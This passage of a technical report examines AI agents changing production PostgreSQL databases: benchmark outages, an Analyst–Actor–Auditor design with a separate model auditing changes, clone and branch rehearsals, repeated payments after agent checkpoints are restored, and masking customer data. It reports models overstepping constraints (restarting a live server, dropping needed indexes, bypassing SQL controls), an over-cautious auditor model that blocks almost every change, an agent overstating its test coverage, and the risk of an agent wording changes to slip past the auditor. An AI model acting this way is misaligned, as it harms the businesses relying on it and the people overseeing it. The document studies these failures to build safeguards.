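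The models broke a cluster 13 times when acting alone. PostgresAI argues that the outages come from valid SQL run on a huge table or under live traffic, and rarely from bad syntax. The best models can already produce the safe forms of most commands.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score but failed one task in all five attempts. The task implied that the server must not restart, and the model violated this constraint every time. Three attempts broke the live primary. The other two stopped in rehearsal, but only because the change exceeded a threshold the model had set itself.

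Rehearsing on a clone is a poor way to catch this mistake, because restarting a clone disrupts nobody. It is better to use a simple program that checks PostgreSQL's own list of which settings need a restart and refuses to change those unless the user has agreed to a restart.

### Analyst, Actor and Auditor

PostgresAI proposes a design called AAA, after its three roles. Suppose the shop wants to make the customer number compulsory on every order:

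1. The *Analyst*, a language model, investigates the database and writes a change request. It can experiment on clones but can't write to production.
2. The *Actor*, an ordinary program with fixed rules, runs each step on a two-server clone. It stops if queries break, a lock holds up other sessions or replication hangs.
3. The *Auditor*, a separate language model, reviews the request and the measurements from the clone. It approves the change, rejects it or sends it back to the Analyst.
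4. The Actor applies the approved steps to production.
5. Both models receive the results from production, which should improve later requests and reviews.

Only the Actor can write to production. In sw-postgres-mcp, by contrast, the agent that previews a change also commits it, and a person gets involved only when the change is large or alters the schema. PostgresAI hopes AAA could let one experienced engineer oversee 1,000 clusters.

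### Twelve of thirteen harms

PostgresAI tested the design on the changes that the models had already made. The Actor's rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others.

PostgresAI itself calls this replay retrospective and in-sample. It was retrospective because the models had already made their changes, so no Analyst had to respond to a rejection or had a chance to find wording that would get a bad change past the Auditor. It was in-sample because PostgresAI used the same changes to find the failures and to test the remedy, so its engineers could have written a rule for every failure they had seen. A fair test would need new changes that nobody had looked at while designing the rules.

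Thirteen harms is also a small sample. If the harms were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share blocked would run from 64% to 99.8%. But they may well not be independent, since one model made the same mistake five times out of five.

The 99.7% figure also needs care, because the 378 changes were "safe or unclassified". If some of the unclassified changes were harmful, the figure includes mistaken approvals as successes.

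Even taken at face value, the result falls short of the company's goal. Suppose each of 1,000 clusters gets one change a week, with the same proportion of harmful ones as in the benchmark. That makes about 33 harmful changes a week, of which two or three would get through. This is far better than 33, but still a lot of outages for one engineer. (Everyday changes are probably less dangerous than tasks chosen for a benchmark.)

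Nikolay Samokhvalov, who wrote the report, founded and runs PostgresAI. On its 2025 product page, *Postgres copilot*, the company promises to test each recommendation on a clone of the customer's real data, so the report's main finding also helps sell the product. The report does list several harmful changes that clones missed, and these results are easier to believe because they count against the product.

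*DiagDBench* (2026), an independent benchmark, tests whether agents can diagnose and repair faults in running databases. It has 454 test cases annotated by experts and covers two database systems and three hardware configurations. It found persistent limitations in several agents, which makes it plausible that agents acting alone do damage, but this is little evidence of whether a clone would have prevented the damage. Its reference list includes *DBA-Bench*, another benchmark for agents that operate databases, which PostgresAI describes as complementary to its own.

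### Four milliseconds on a small table, forty seconds on a large one

Suppose the shop has grown from 10,000 orders to 100 million. The agent makes the customer number compulsory:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN customer_id SET NOT NULL;
```

PostgreSQL has to read every row to check that none lacks a customer number, and it locks the table against all other use meanwhile. At 200 bytes per row, the old table takes up 2 MB and the new one 20 GB. If the server reads 500 MB per second, the check takes 4 milliseconds on the old table and 40 seconds on the new one.

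For those 40 seconds, nobody can place or view an order. If the website sends 50 queries a second to this table and has 100 database connections, all the connections are stuck waiting after two seconds, so pages unrelated to orders fail too.

*Zero-Downtime Postgres Migrations*, an engineer's first-hand and apparently unverified account, describes an outage of this type. The engineer added a required column to a table of 38 million rows. The change had taken 200 milliseconds in development, but in production it took down an internal tool for 42 minutes.

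The agent can avoid the long lock by splitting the work:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD CONSTRAINT customer_present
  CHECK (customer_id IS NOT NULL) NOT VALID;
ALTER TABLE orders VALIDATE CONSTRAINT customer_present;
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN customer_id SET NOT NULL;
```

The first statement applies the rule only to new rows, so it needs the exclusive lock only briefly. The second checks the 100 million existing rows while customers can keep using the table. The third can then skip that check, because the second has already confirmed that no customer number is missing.

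A full-size clone would have revealed the 40-second lock, and storage clones are normally full-size. Small test tables are riskier. In an example from PostgresAI, deleting a table takes milliseconds on a lab copy with 128 rows. One of its scenarios has a production table of 5.1 TiB. PostgreSQL splits tables into 1 GB files by default, so the 128 rows fit in one file, while the production table needs more than 5,000. The standby must also remove these files, and because it replays the log in order, all later changes wait until it has finished.

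Transaction boundaries matter as much as size. As Samokhvalov explains, PostgreSQL releases these table locks only at the end of the transaction, so a script that adds a column and fills in 100 million values in a single transaction blocks the table until the last value is written. If the rehearsal commits each statement separately, the exclusive lock lasts only milliseconds and the problem doesn't show up.

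### The queue behind a waiting lock

A fast statement can also cause a long outage just by waiting for its lock. An ALTER TABLE stuck behind a slow report holds up every new query on the table, and a quiet clone doesn't reveal this. PostgresAI points out that NOT VALID doesn't prevent the queue, because even a brief exclusive lock has to wait for the queries ahead of it.

People overlook this queue too. Samokhvalov (2021) writes in *Zero-downtime Postgres schema migrations need this* that he saw it surprise experienced engineers in dozens of busy projects.

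The usual remedy is a short lock timeout with retries. If the report needs another eight minutes and there is no timeout, customers can't use the orders table during that time. With a two-second timeout and a 30-second pause between attempts, the script tries about 15 times, and customers wait at most two seconds during each attempt. The table is unavailable about 6% of the time, which most customers won't notice.

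Some migration tools do this automatically. Doctolib's *Safe PG Migrations* limits both the wait for a lock and the statement to five seconds by default, so it would also have stopped the 40-second check early. Xata's *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue* describes pgroll, a tool that retries after a timeout.

A rehearsal on a clone can't predict how long a migration will wait in production, because that depends on what else is running at the time, but it can test what the script does when it has to wait. The tester starts a long query on the clone, runs the migration, and checks that it gives up after two seconds and retries. A script without a timeout fails this test even on a table with ten rows.

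### An index that only the replica uses

Every PostgreSQL server keeps its own count of how often queries use each index. If the shop's staff search for orders by postcode only on a read replica, to reduce load on the primary, the primary's count for the postcode index will be zero. An agent looking for unused indexes on the primary will then wrongly flag this one.

xAI's Grok 4.7 made this mistake in the benchmark. It dropped indexes that looked unused on the primary and crippled a read replica that needed them. A PostgreSQL replica of this type repeats every change made on the primary, so the shop can't keep the index on the replica alone. Each postcode search then has to read the whole 20 GB table instead of a few pages.

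A rehearsal that checked only the primary didn't catch the problem with dropping the index. Adding a standby to the clone isn't enough, because losing an index doesn't slow a standby that runs no queries. The standby also has to run the searches that production's replica handles.

An easier way to catch this mistake is to add up the counts from all of production's servers before dropping anything. The counts have to go back far enough to include rare but important jobs, such as a monthly invoice run. Production provides the best evidence here because, as the section on Neon explained, a clone often lacks these counts.

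### Settings that stop a standby

An agent can also break a cluster without changing any tables. The setting `max_locks_per_transaction` determines how much memory PostgreSQL reserves for tracking locks. Its value on a standby must be at least as high as on the primary. If the agent raises the value from 64 to 256 on the primary alone, the standby stops replaying the log when it reaches the record of the change.

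The standby still answers queries, but its data no longer changes, so a customer who has just paid might see the order as unpaid on a page that reads from the standby. Replay resumes only after somebody restarts the standby with a value of at least 256. The agent should have changed the standby before the primary, but the sequence doesn't matter on a clone with a single server.

The setting `synchronous_standby_names` lists the standbys that must confirm a commit before the primary reports success. Suppose production's standby connects under the name `shop_standby`, but the agent sets the value to `shop_replica`. The primary then waits for a server that doesn't exist. Customers can still browse, but each new order hangs at the commit.

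A clone can also mislead in the opposite direction, when a rehearsal fails for a change that would have worked in production. If the clone's standby connects as `clone_standby`, the correct production setting causes a hang on the clone. The clone's standby therefore needs the same name as the original, on a network where the two can't be confused. An always-rollback transaction can't test the change instead, because PostgreSQL doesn't allow ALTER SYSTEM, its command for changing such settings, inside a transaction block.

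### A fast test that reassured, and noise that alarmed

PostgresAI found that for most models, real measurements from a clone cleared up false alarms, such as concern about a lock that turns out to last a few milliseconds even under load. But the measurements misled two models, in opposite directions.

GLM-5.3 approved a dangerous SET NOT NULL because the rehearsal had been fast. The measurement was right, but the model didn't allow for how small the clone's table was. In the shop's case, multiplying 4 milliseconds by 10,000, the ratio of the table sizes, gives the 40 seconds. An ordinary program can do this multiplication for any step that reads the whole table. It should give the Auditor the estimate for production and the type of lock, because "passed in 4 ms" includes neither.

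Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted to noisy measurements and blocked almost everything. Measurements on clones are noisy because the clones' caches start empty and other clones may be using the same disks. Suppose the Auditor receives 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of looking abnormal when nothing is wrong. If it rejects a change whenever at least one measurement looks abnormal, it will reject 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of harmless changes.

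A control run would help. The Actor can apply the same load to a second clone that lacks the change and report only the differences that recur when it repeats the test. This doubles the work of the rehearsal, though copy-on-write keeps the extra storage small.

People who need their changes would soon look for a way around an overcautious Auditor, even though one that blocked everything would have stopped all 13 harms. Overall accuracy is no better a measure than the number of harms stopped. If the unclassified changes were all safe, an Auditor that approved everything would be right about 378 of 391 changes, or 97%, while preventing no harm. PostgresAI is right to report the two rates separately.

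### What the rehearsal has to reproduce

The requirements differ from one change to the next:

| Change | What the clone needs | What a poorer clone misses |
| - | - | - |
| Correcting values in rows | Current rows, constraints and triggers | Wrong rows, duplicates, side effects of triggers |
| Making a column compulsory | All the rows, at full size | Missing values, and a lock that lasts as long as the check |
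| Adding a column | A long query already running on the table | The queue behind the waiting lock |
| Dropping an index | The replicas and the queries they handle | Searches that become slow on a replica |
| Deleting a huge table | The full-size table and a standby | A standby that falls behind |
| Changing replication settings | Standbys with production's names and settings | Commits that hang |
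| Adding a function that creates temporary tables | Production's number of connections, including idle ones | Contention between sessions |

The last row comes from another of PostgresAI's examples. A function that creates a temporary table and drops it at commit works well when no other sessions are open. But each new table changes PostgreSQL's catalogue of tables, and PostgreSQL has to notify every session that keeps part of the catalogue in memory. With thousands of idle connections, the sessions compete for access to the queue of notices, a problem that a test with ten busy connections wouldn't reproduce.

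Refunding the forty test orders needs only the first row of the table. An ordinary branch is enough, and copying a whole cluster with its traffic would be wasteful. Because the refund commits on the branch, it also tests the constraints that PostgreSQL checks only at commit. (Masked values can change the outcome, as the section on personal data explains.) Samokhvalov (2024) already made a similar division in *Postgres.AI Bot. Towards LLM OS for Postgres*. His company's earlier assistant used single-session clones to check syntax and how PostgreSQL plans and runs a query, and a separate type of experiment for other questions.

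Realistic traffic is the hardest part to supply. GitLab's *Benchmarking Database Instances* recommends combining artificial load with a replay of real queries, and including data sets too large for PostgreSQL's memory cache. It also recommends excluding heavy unrelated work, which makes sense for measuring a machine. Excluding that work would be a mistake when rehearsing an ALTER TABLE, because the nightly backup or the slow report causes the queue.

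A replay works best if the clone starts from the database's state when the recording began. Otherwise, a recorded payment may refer to an order that doesn't exist on the clone yet, or that somebody has already paid for.

The clone should also run the same version of PostgreSQL as production. InfoQ's *PostgreSQL 19 Released with Online Table Repacking and Query Planning Controls* (2026) reports that version 19 changes query planning. If the shop's production database still runs version 18, a clone on version 19 may choose a different plan for the same query.

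PGAIBench probably makes clones look more faithful than they are in practice. Its "production" was a test cluster with two servers and a load that PostgresAI designed, so a two-server clone could match it closely. A real shop's database may have three servers, monthly jobs and a surge of customers when a sale starts.

Some faults will therefore appear only in production. Agent Swarm's *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (2026) describes how a team used AI agents to move its production system to PostgreSQL. The team copied 24 million rows three times, switched over at 01:44 and got the first error at 01:46. The error could have had many causes, but the timing fits a fault that copying the data hadn't exposed.

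The Actor should keep its safeguards on when it applies an approved change to production. It should use the same two-second limit on locks, watch the standby, and stop before the next step if replay falls behind. For some steps it also needs a tested way to undo the change. Undoing a wrong setting may take seconds, but rebuilding a dropped index on 100 million orders takes much longer, and the searches that need it stay slow until the rebuild finishes.

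## Payments, messages and other effects outside the database

*External effects* are changes outside the database that a rollback can't undo, such as sent emails and payments. They are harder to repair than a dropped index, which an administrator can rebuild, because no database command can reverse them. An agent can cause them from a branch or an always-rollback transaction, even if the sandbox works perfectly and production's tables never change.

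### Output that a system cannot recall

The problem is much older than language models. Jim Gray, who developed much of the theory of database transactions, said in an interview with Dr. Dobb's that work can be undone only if its actions are reversible. He gave drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile as examples of actions that people can only compensate for afterwards.

Crash recovery has the same problem. A long-running program saves *checkpoints*, copies of its state, and restarts from the latest one after a crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) defines the "outside world" as the input and output devices that cannot roll back. If a program prints a cheque, crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, it prints the cheque again. The standard remedy is to delay each output until the system can guarantee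 that it will never roll back the state that produced that output.

A transaction that always rolls back never commits, so none of its output should leave the database. PostgreSQL holds back its own NOTIFY messages until the transaction commits, but it can't hold back a request that a function sends directly to another server.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish actions that an agent can reverse exactly, such as creating a file, from those it can only compensate for. For example, it can send a correction after a mistaken email or cancel a ticket for a fee. They assume that even compensation is impossible or too expensive for a settled payment. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, add that an exact undo is possible only if no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. If an agent mistakenly marks an order as paid and the warehouse ships it, restoring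 the old status doesn't bring back the parcel.

### A trigger that calls the payment service

The shop's restocking trigger changes only other tables, so a rollback undoes its work. Suppose the shop also has a trigger that asks its payment provider to return the money whenever an order becomes "refunded". The trigger uses an extension that lets database functions send web requests. A rehearsal then goes like this:

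1. The tool sends BEGIN, and the agent's UPDATE marks an order as refunded.
2. The trigger sends a request to the payment provider and waits.
3. The provider pays the customer and returns a refund number, which the trigger saves in the payments table.
4. The tool sends ROLLBACK, and PostgreSQL discards the new status and the refund number.

The customer now has the money, but the shop's database has no record of the refund. If somebody later runs the approved statement for real, the shop may pay the customer again.

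An UPDATE without the filter would try to refund all 10,000 orders. At 50 milliseconds per request, that would take more than eight minutes, so the ten-second limit from the earlier rehearsal would cancel the statement after about 200 requests. At $50 per order, the shop would already have paid out $10,000, and the agent would receive only a timeout error.

An agent with read-only access can still cause effects outside the database. A SELECT can call functions, as Waghmare and Sufi warn, and PostgreSQL's read-only mode doesn't stop a function from sending a web request.

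The administrator can deny the agent's role the right to execute the function that sends requests. PostgreSQL lets every role execute new functions by default, so the administrator has to revoke this general right and then grant it to the shop's own software. The trigger runs with the agent's rights, so the UPDATE now fails with a permission error and no refund is paid. However, the agent can no longer rehearse refunds. The restocking trigger could be repaired by running its function with its owner's rights, but doing the same here would let the requests through again.

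A safer design is for the trigger only to add a row to a queue table, and for a separate program to send the requests listed there. That program never sees uncommitted rows, so a rehearsal that rolls back sends no requests. The agent can still count the rows before the rollback and find, for example, that its change would send 10,000 requests instead of the 40 it expected.

### Scheduled jobs, webhooks and keys on a branch

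The queue table doesn't offer the same protection on a branch, because the agent's writes commit there. If a copy of the sending program runs against the branch, it sends the requests in the new rows to the real payment provider.

A branch can cause external effects before the agent writes anything, because it starts with all of its parent's tables, and many applications keep job schedules and email queues in tables. Suppose one of the shop's nightly jobs emails a reminder to 300 customers with unpaid invoices. If each branch's server also runs the schedule, ten branches left open overnight will send 3,000 extra reminders. If 25 emails were in the queue when a branch was created, production will send them and the branch may send them again.

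Another table might contain *webhooks*, web addresses that the shop's software calls when something happens. When the agent marks a test order as paid on the branch, the software may call the warehouse's webhook, and somebody packs a real parcel. The branch may also inherit the shop's keys for its payment and email services. A schedule or key does nothing until a program reads it, so whether it causes real effects depends on the branching system and on which other programs the team starts. The team should test this with a harmless job before giving agents branches.

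Another risk is that the test copy of the shop's software may read the real payment key from its settings file. Ang and colleagues describe how a single web request from an agent can start background jobs, call outside services, write files and change the database. The database branch isolates only the database changes. Order number 10,001 can exist both in production and on the branch, so an agent that uses the real key to refund its test order may refund a real customer's order instead.

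The software that creates the branch should therefore clean it before it gives the agent the address. With suitable tables, this takes three statements:

```sql
UPDATE scheduled_jobs SET enabled = false;
DELETE FROM outgoing_requests;
UPDATE service_settings
SET payment_key = 'test-key', warehouse_url = NULL;
```

A job could start before these statements finish, so the branch should begin on a network with no outside access. After the cleaning, the team can allow the few addresses that the test needs. The software has to repeat the cleaning after every reset, because a reset copies the real keys and the schedule from the parent again. It also has to check which database it is connected to before each cleaning, because on production the same three statements would stop the shop's reminders and delete its unsent refunds.

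The network block is more reliable than the cleaning script, which covers only the tables that somebody remembered to include. It also makes it harder for the agent to send customers' data elsewhere. Network access is harder to block for an always-rollback transaction, because it runs on the production server, which may need to reach the payment provider for real customers.

### A payment repeated in ten trials out of ten

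Many agent programs also save checkpoints of the agent itself, including its conversation and progress, so that it can resume after a crash or a user can return to an earlier point. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how restoring these checkpoints affects payments.

In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes the payment and then crashes while fetching the receipt. The software restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. The restored conversation has no record of the payment, so the agent pays again, and Bob receives $1,000.

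The standard way to prevent accidental repeat payments is for the sender to attach a unique reference to each request. If the payment service receives the same reference twice, it returns the first result without paying again. This works when a program saves the reference and reuses it for the retry. In the example, the model generated a new reference after the restoration, so the bank treated the request as a new payment.

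The experiment used Anthropic's Claude Code with the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank that checked references. The agent repeated the payment in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 trials without one. Zheng and colleagues also found that a restored agent could reuse a one-time approval if the service kept no record of used approvals.

The difference is large enough to be convincing even with so few trials. The repeat rate is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 100%, and the experiment tested only one model, with simulated services. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restoration, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

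They attribute the failure to language models, which can produce different text from the same input, even at the most predictable setting, because of rounding differences in the hardware. This variability matters for names and amounts, but a random reference is supposed to be different each time. An ordinary program would also pay twice if it created its reference after the checkpoint and saved it nowhere else.

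This suggests a simple repair. The software around the agent can create the reference and store it outside the checkpoint, or derive it from the task, such as `refund-730` for order 730. If the restored agent tries again, the payment service gets the same reference and doesn't pay twice. (An order with several partial refunds needs a separate reference for each.)

Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, also named ACRFence, which logs irreversible tool calls outside the agent's state. After a restoration, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the agent gets the recorded reply and the call doesn't run. If the recipient or another important detail differs, ACRFence blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new line of work. They haven't built or tested this design. The comparison could also mistake an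 intended second payment for a repeat, for example when a user wants to send Bob $500 twice.

Agents also repeat actions outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues collected reports of such problems in 12 agent programs, including emails that CrewAI sent again. Some of these reports concern ordinary retries or parallel agents, so we can't tell from them how often restored checkpoints are the cause.

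Changing when the checkpoint was saved did not make recovery reliable in tests by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Safe to Resume?*, covers 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources. They interrupted each workflow between the external action and the checkpoint that records it, then let the agent program recover. Recovery failed in 90 workflows when the action came first, typically because the agent repeated it, and in 93 when the checkpoint came first, because the agent skipped an action that had never happened.

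These rates apply to an interruption at the worst possible moment. Rollback left an external effect without a record in 2.3% of the same researchers' 1,735 runs of more ordinary tasks. Few of those tasks used outside services, so an agent that handles refunds all day would probably have a higher rate.

Resetting a database branch can cause the same loss. If the agent lists the refunds it has sent in a table on its branch, a reset deletes the list. The record of external actions has to be stored where neither restoring the agent's checkpoint nor resetting the branch can change it.

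### Copying the program without its database

A checkpoint can leave out the database itself. The BranchBench section described the opposite case, in which an agent branches only the database and its Python program keeps using the old table structure stored in memory.

Copying only the program causes the opposite failure, because all its copies still write to the same database. Suppose the shop's agent makes two copies of its program to compare two ways of storing refund dates. One copy adds a column to the orders table. The other moves the refunds into a new table and deletes the old records while the first copy is still testing with them. Neither test now measures what it was meant to, and if the shared database is the production database, both copies are changing the shop's real data.

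A usable copy therefore needs the program's memory, its files and a database branch from the same moment, and the copied program must connect to the new branch. If the software branches the database and copies the program a second later, the program may hold an order number that doesn't exist on the branch. Pausing the agent between tool calls and letting its database work finish reduces this risk, but Ang and colleagues list consistent copies across separate systems as an open research problem.

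The tool they tested for saving such state, named Checkpoint-lite, uses copy-on-write. Their preliminary timings compare it with ordinary containers, and with Podman, a container program, combined with CRIU, which saves running processes:

| State to save | Checkpoint-lite | Comparison |
| - | - | - |
| Files only | 66 ms, regardless of size | 11.21 s for 2 GB with containers |
| 1 GB of memory and files | 1.46 s | 8.84 s with Podman and CRIU |

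Saving an agent's state before each of a dozen tool calls adds less than a second in total if only files are saved, and about 18 seconds if memory is included. These delays are acceptable compared with the time the model takes to respond, though an agent that explores hundreds of states might include memory only when necessary. Even a perfect copy of the program, its files and its database doesn't include the bank's records, so restoring it doesn't reverse a payment.

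### Cordon: checking the whole task before anything leaves

Since nobody can recall a message, Cordon delays it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a program that runs between an agent and its tools and treats the whole task as one transaction. In their example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable, but the summary could carry the key into the message. Cordon handles the task as follows:

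1. It intercepts each tool call and assigns it to the task. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon blocks the call or records it as a violation.
2. It applies file changes to *shadow state*, a separate view of the files. The agent can read its changes there, while the real files stay as they were.
3. It puts outward actions, such as the Slack message, into an *outbox*. Each entry includes the recipient, the content, a reference against duplicates and whether the message has gone out.
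4. It records which results the agent used for which later steps, so the path from the logs through the summary to the message is visible.
5. At the end, it checks the file changes, the waiting messages, their origins and the agent's permissions together.
6. If everything passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both. It can also hold a message until a person approves it.

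After a crash, Cordon sends a message again only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through.

Chen and colleagues describe shadow state for files, not SQL tables, but a database branch could serve the same purpose, with the shop's queue table as the outbox. The team could then check the forty changed orders and the forty waiting refund requests together before either takes effect.

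To evaluate Cordon, Chen and colleagues created 45 tasks that each led to a harmful effect when the agent ran without protection. Cordon stopped all 45 effects, while existing types of defence stopped 14, detected 5 only after the damage and missed 26.

This is a good result, but the test suits Cordon, whose developers designed the tasks and wrote the programs that represented the other defences. The score of 14 combines nine types of defence, each tested on its own five tasks, so it doesn't show how well any one of them, or several together, would have done on all 45. Only two of the five kinds of risk, covering 18 tasks, involve secrets leaving through a message or a command. The other three involve dangerous file changes and mass deletions, and no task involves a repeated payment.

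Cordon adds a moderate delay. An average task took 25.6 seconds without it and 31.4 seconds when a risky action waited for approval and received it. When Cordon rejected the risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because those tasks ended early. Cordon didn't noticeably hurt performance on harmless tasks. On part of τ-bench, which tests conversations with customers, the agent succeeded in 90% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it.

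All of this depends on actions going through Cordon. A plugin that sends its own email bypasses the outbox, as PocketOS's agent bypassed every SQL control by calling PocketOS's hosting company directly. Somebody also has to decide which tools have effects worth holding back, which can be hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 tool servers and labelled 115 irreversible. When one of the two reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo. A single reviewer who had helped write the paper can't establish which ratings are right, but the disagreement suggests holding back any tool whose effects are in doubt.

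### Continuing without the real reply

Holding back an action makes the sandbox less realistic when the agent needs a reply. An agent can send a Slack message at the end of a task without needing a reply, but it needs to know whether the payment provider refused a refund, and it has to save the tracking number from a courier booking with the order. It gets neither reply while the requests wait in the outbox.

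One option is to pause the task when the agent makes an outside request. The team checks the work so far, applies it to production and sends the request. Once the real reply arrives, the agent continues on a new branch. Each part runs as it would in production, but the team can no longer discard the whole task if the second part goes wrong.

The agent can sometimes continue with a placeholder. It sets the order's status to "refund requested", and another program changes it to "refunded" when the provider confirms the refund. This works well if the remaining steps don't depend on the provider's response, but not if the agent has to issue a voucher when the refund fails.

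Otherwise, the agent needs a simulated reply. Ang and colleagues suggest replaying recorded replies or using a *world model*, which predicts how the outside service would respond. A recording works only if the agent's request matches an earlier one, and Zheng and colleagues found that an agent may change its request even when it repeats the same step. A recorded reply about order 512 also doesn't show whether the provider would refund order 730. A world model can respond to any request, but its response is a guess.

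Suppose an agent prepares 200 customer refunds on a branch, and the simulated provider accepts them all. In production, the real provider refuses six because the customers have closed their accounts. If the agent's script marks each refund as "refunded" before reading the provider's reply, those six customers see "refunded" but never receive their money. The simulator should refuse some requests and leave others unanswered, so the agent has to handle both. The simulator still can't predict which refunds the real provider will refuse. The shop can send a few real requests first and compare the replies with the simulated ones before sending the rest.

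## Personal data in branches, and what deleting a branch removes

A branch keeps an agent's writes out of production but still lets the agent read production data. In *Every AI agent needs a database it can break*, a post for Xata, Dascalescu calculates that fifty agents can each have a writable branch of a 1 TB production database for about 1.05 TB of storage in total, if each agent changes 0.1% of the data. The post doesn't mention masking, and without further precautions all fifty agents can read every customer's name and address.

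### One customer's record, from production to a log

Suppose the shop has 8,000 customers, and an agent has to add a rule that no two of them may share an email address. One of the customers is Maria Lopez. Her record travels like this:

1. Production stores a row with her name, email address and home address.
2. The software around the agent creates a branch. With copy-on-write storage, her row doesn't move, but the agent can now read it.
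3. The agent runs `SELECT * FROM customers LIMIT 5` to see what the table looks like, and Maria's row is in the result.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends it to the company that runs the model. Such software usually resends the whole conversation with every call, so if the agent makes a dozen queries, her address may go out ten times or more.
5. The software saves the conversation in a log, and perhaps also in a checkpoint.

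Deleting the branch doesn't affect the last two steps. An always-rollback transaction has the same problem, because a rollback can't remove a row from the model's context.

The branch may also give the agent production's passwords. According to Neon's *Manage branches*, a new branch has the same PostgreSQL roles and passwords as its parent, unless the parent is a *protected* branch. If production is unprotected, an agent with the password for its branch needs only production's address to log in to production. Lakebase has the same default, according to Databricks' *Protected branches*, and generates new passwords only for the children of protected branches. The shop should therefore protect production before it creates the first branch for an agent.

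For the forty refunds, the simplest way to protect Maria's record is to give the agent a role that can't read the customers table. This doesn't work for adding the email rule, because only a table's owner can add a constraint, and the owner can normally read the table.

### Empty, invented and masked copies

The safest copy contains no customer data. Neon's *Schema-only branches* describes branches that have production's tables and columns but no rows. An agent could write its migration there, but adding a uniqueness constraint to an empty table always succeeds, even if duplicates in production would make it fail. A model can quickly fill the table with thousands of invented customers, but that data will contain only the problems someone thought to include.

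Schema-only branches share no storage with production, and Neon limits each one to 20 GB even on its Scale plan. Restoring one from another branch copies that branch's rows as well as its structure, which can put real customer data in a branch meant to exclude it.

*Masking* keeps the rows and replaces the sensitive values. Neon introduced it as a beta feature in Neon's *Data masking (Beta)* (2025), using an extension named PostgreSQL Anonymizer. The announcement of the extension's version 2.3 on PostgreSQL's website lists several methods, and each damages different tests:

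| Method | Example | What survives | What a test may miss |
| - | - | - | - |
| Faking | Maria Lopez becomes Anna Berg | The general format | Duplicates and odd spellings |
| Shuffling | Customers swap postcodes | Every value, including duplicates | Links between columns, such as postcode and city |
| Noise | $50.00 becomes $52.17 | Rough averages | Totals that should match their items |
| Generalisation | A birth date becomes a decade | Rough groups | Exact age limits |
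| Pseudonymisation | One address always gets the same replacement | Duplicates | Errors in the original text |

Even a sensible anonymization rule can remove the cases an agent needs to test. An example in Neon's *Data anonymization API reference* replaces each person's age with a random number between 25 and 65, so an agent testing a discount for customers under 25 would find nobody who qualifies.

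According to Neon's *Data anonymization*, Neon creates the branch with the real data and masks it afterwards. The branch accepts no connections while the masking runs, but for a branch created through the API, masking starts automatically only if the request includes an option for it. Software that creates a branch and immediately passes its address to the agent could therefore expose real customer data. The software should wait until Neon reports the branch's state as `anonymized`.

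That state doesn't guarantee that every sensitive column is masked, because Neon masks only columns that have a rule. Updating the rules through the API replaces the whole list, so if a colleague adds a rule for phone numbers before the first masking and doesn't repeat the others, the masking finishes successfully but leaves the real email addresses in place. A newly added column has no rule until someone writes one, and a free-text column with notes such as "call Maria after six" may not have one either. The software should refuse to release a branch until every column either has a masking rule or is on a list of columns approved as harmless.

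Masking every branch separately loses the storage savings of copy-on-write, because each branch has to store its own masked version of the customers table. Neon suggests creating one anonymized branch from production and creating the staging, development and preview branches from that. Agents' branches can be created from it too, so that they share the masked rows and can be used without waiting for masking.

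However, the masked parent gets out of date. Neon can't reset an anonymized branch to its parent, and rerunning the masking only masks the masked values again. To get this week's orders, the team has to create a new masked parent and move the agents to branches of it.

### A uniqueness rule that passes on masked data

Suppose twelve of the shop's customers have registered twice with the same email address. The table then has 8,000 rows but only 7,988 different addresses. The agent's migration is one statement:

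```sql
ALTER TABLE customers
  ADD CONSTRAINT one_account_per_email UNIQUE (email);
```

On an ordinary branch, the statement fails because of these duplicates, as in the similar example in the section on Replit. On a masked branch, the result depends on the masking rule. Neon's documentation includes this one:

```sql
pg_catalog.concat(anon.dummy_uuidv4(), '@example.com')
```

It gives every row a new random address, so the branch has 8,000 different addresses and adding the constraint succeeds. The agent reports that it tested the migration on all 8,000 customers, but the migration then fails in production.

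Neon recommends unique random addresses for columns that already have a uniqueness rule, which is reasonable because those columns have no duplicates to lose. Unique random addresses are the wrong choice for the shop's column because it doesn't have that rule yet.

Picking each masked address at random from a limited set causes the opposite error. With a million possible addresses and 8,000 customers, the expected number of matching pairs is 8,000 × 7,999 / 2 / 1,000,000, or about 32. The constraint then fails because of duplicates that don't exist in production, and the agent may write code to merge the accounts of unrelated customers.

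| Email addresses on the branch | Different addresses | Adding the rule |
| - | - | - |
| Real | 7,988 | Fails because of the real duplicates |
| Random and unique | 8,000 | Succeeds |
| Random, from a million possibilities | About 7,968 | Fails because of invented duplicates |
| Computed from the real address and a secret key | 7,988 | Fails because of the real duplicates |

Pseudonymisation, in the last row, gives two accounts with the same address the same replacement, so the duplicates survive. But anyone who has the key can compute Maria's replacement and find her row, so the key must not be on the branch. It also misses near-duplicates. If the new rule ignores capital letters, "Maria@" and "maria@" should count as the same address, but they get unrelated replacements unless the masking ignores capitals too.

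A second option is to have an ordinary program run the agent's finished script on an unmasked branch that no model can read, much as Replit does before publishing. The program should return the error code and the constraint's name but not the full message, because PostgreSQL includes the duplicate value there, in this case a customer's email address. This is probably the best compromise for schema changes, because the agent can experiment freely on masked rows and the final test still uses the real ones.

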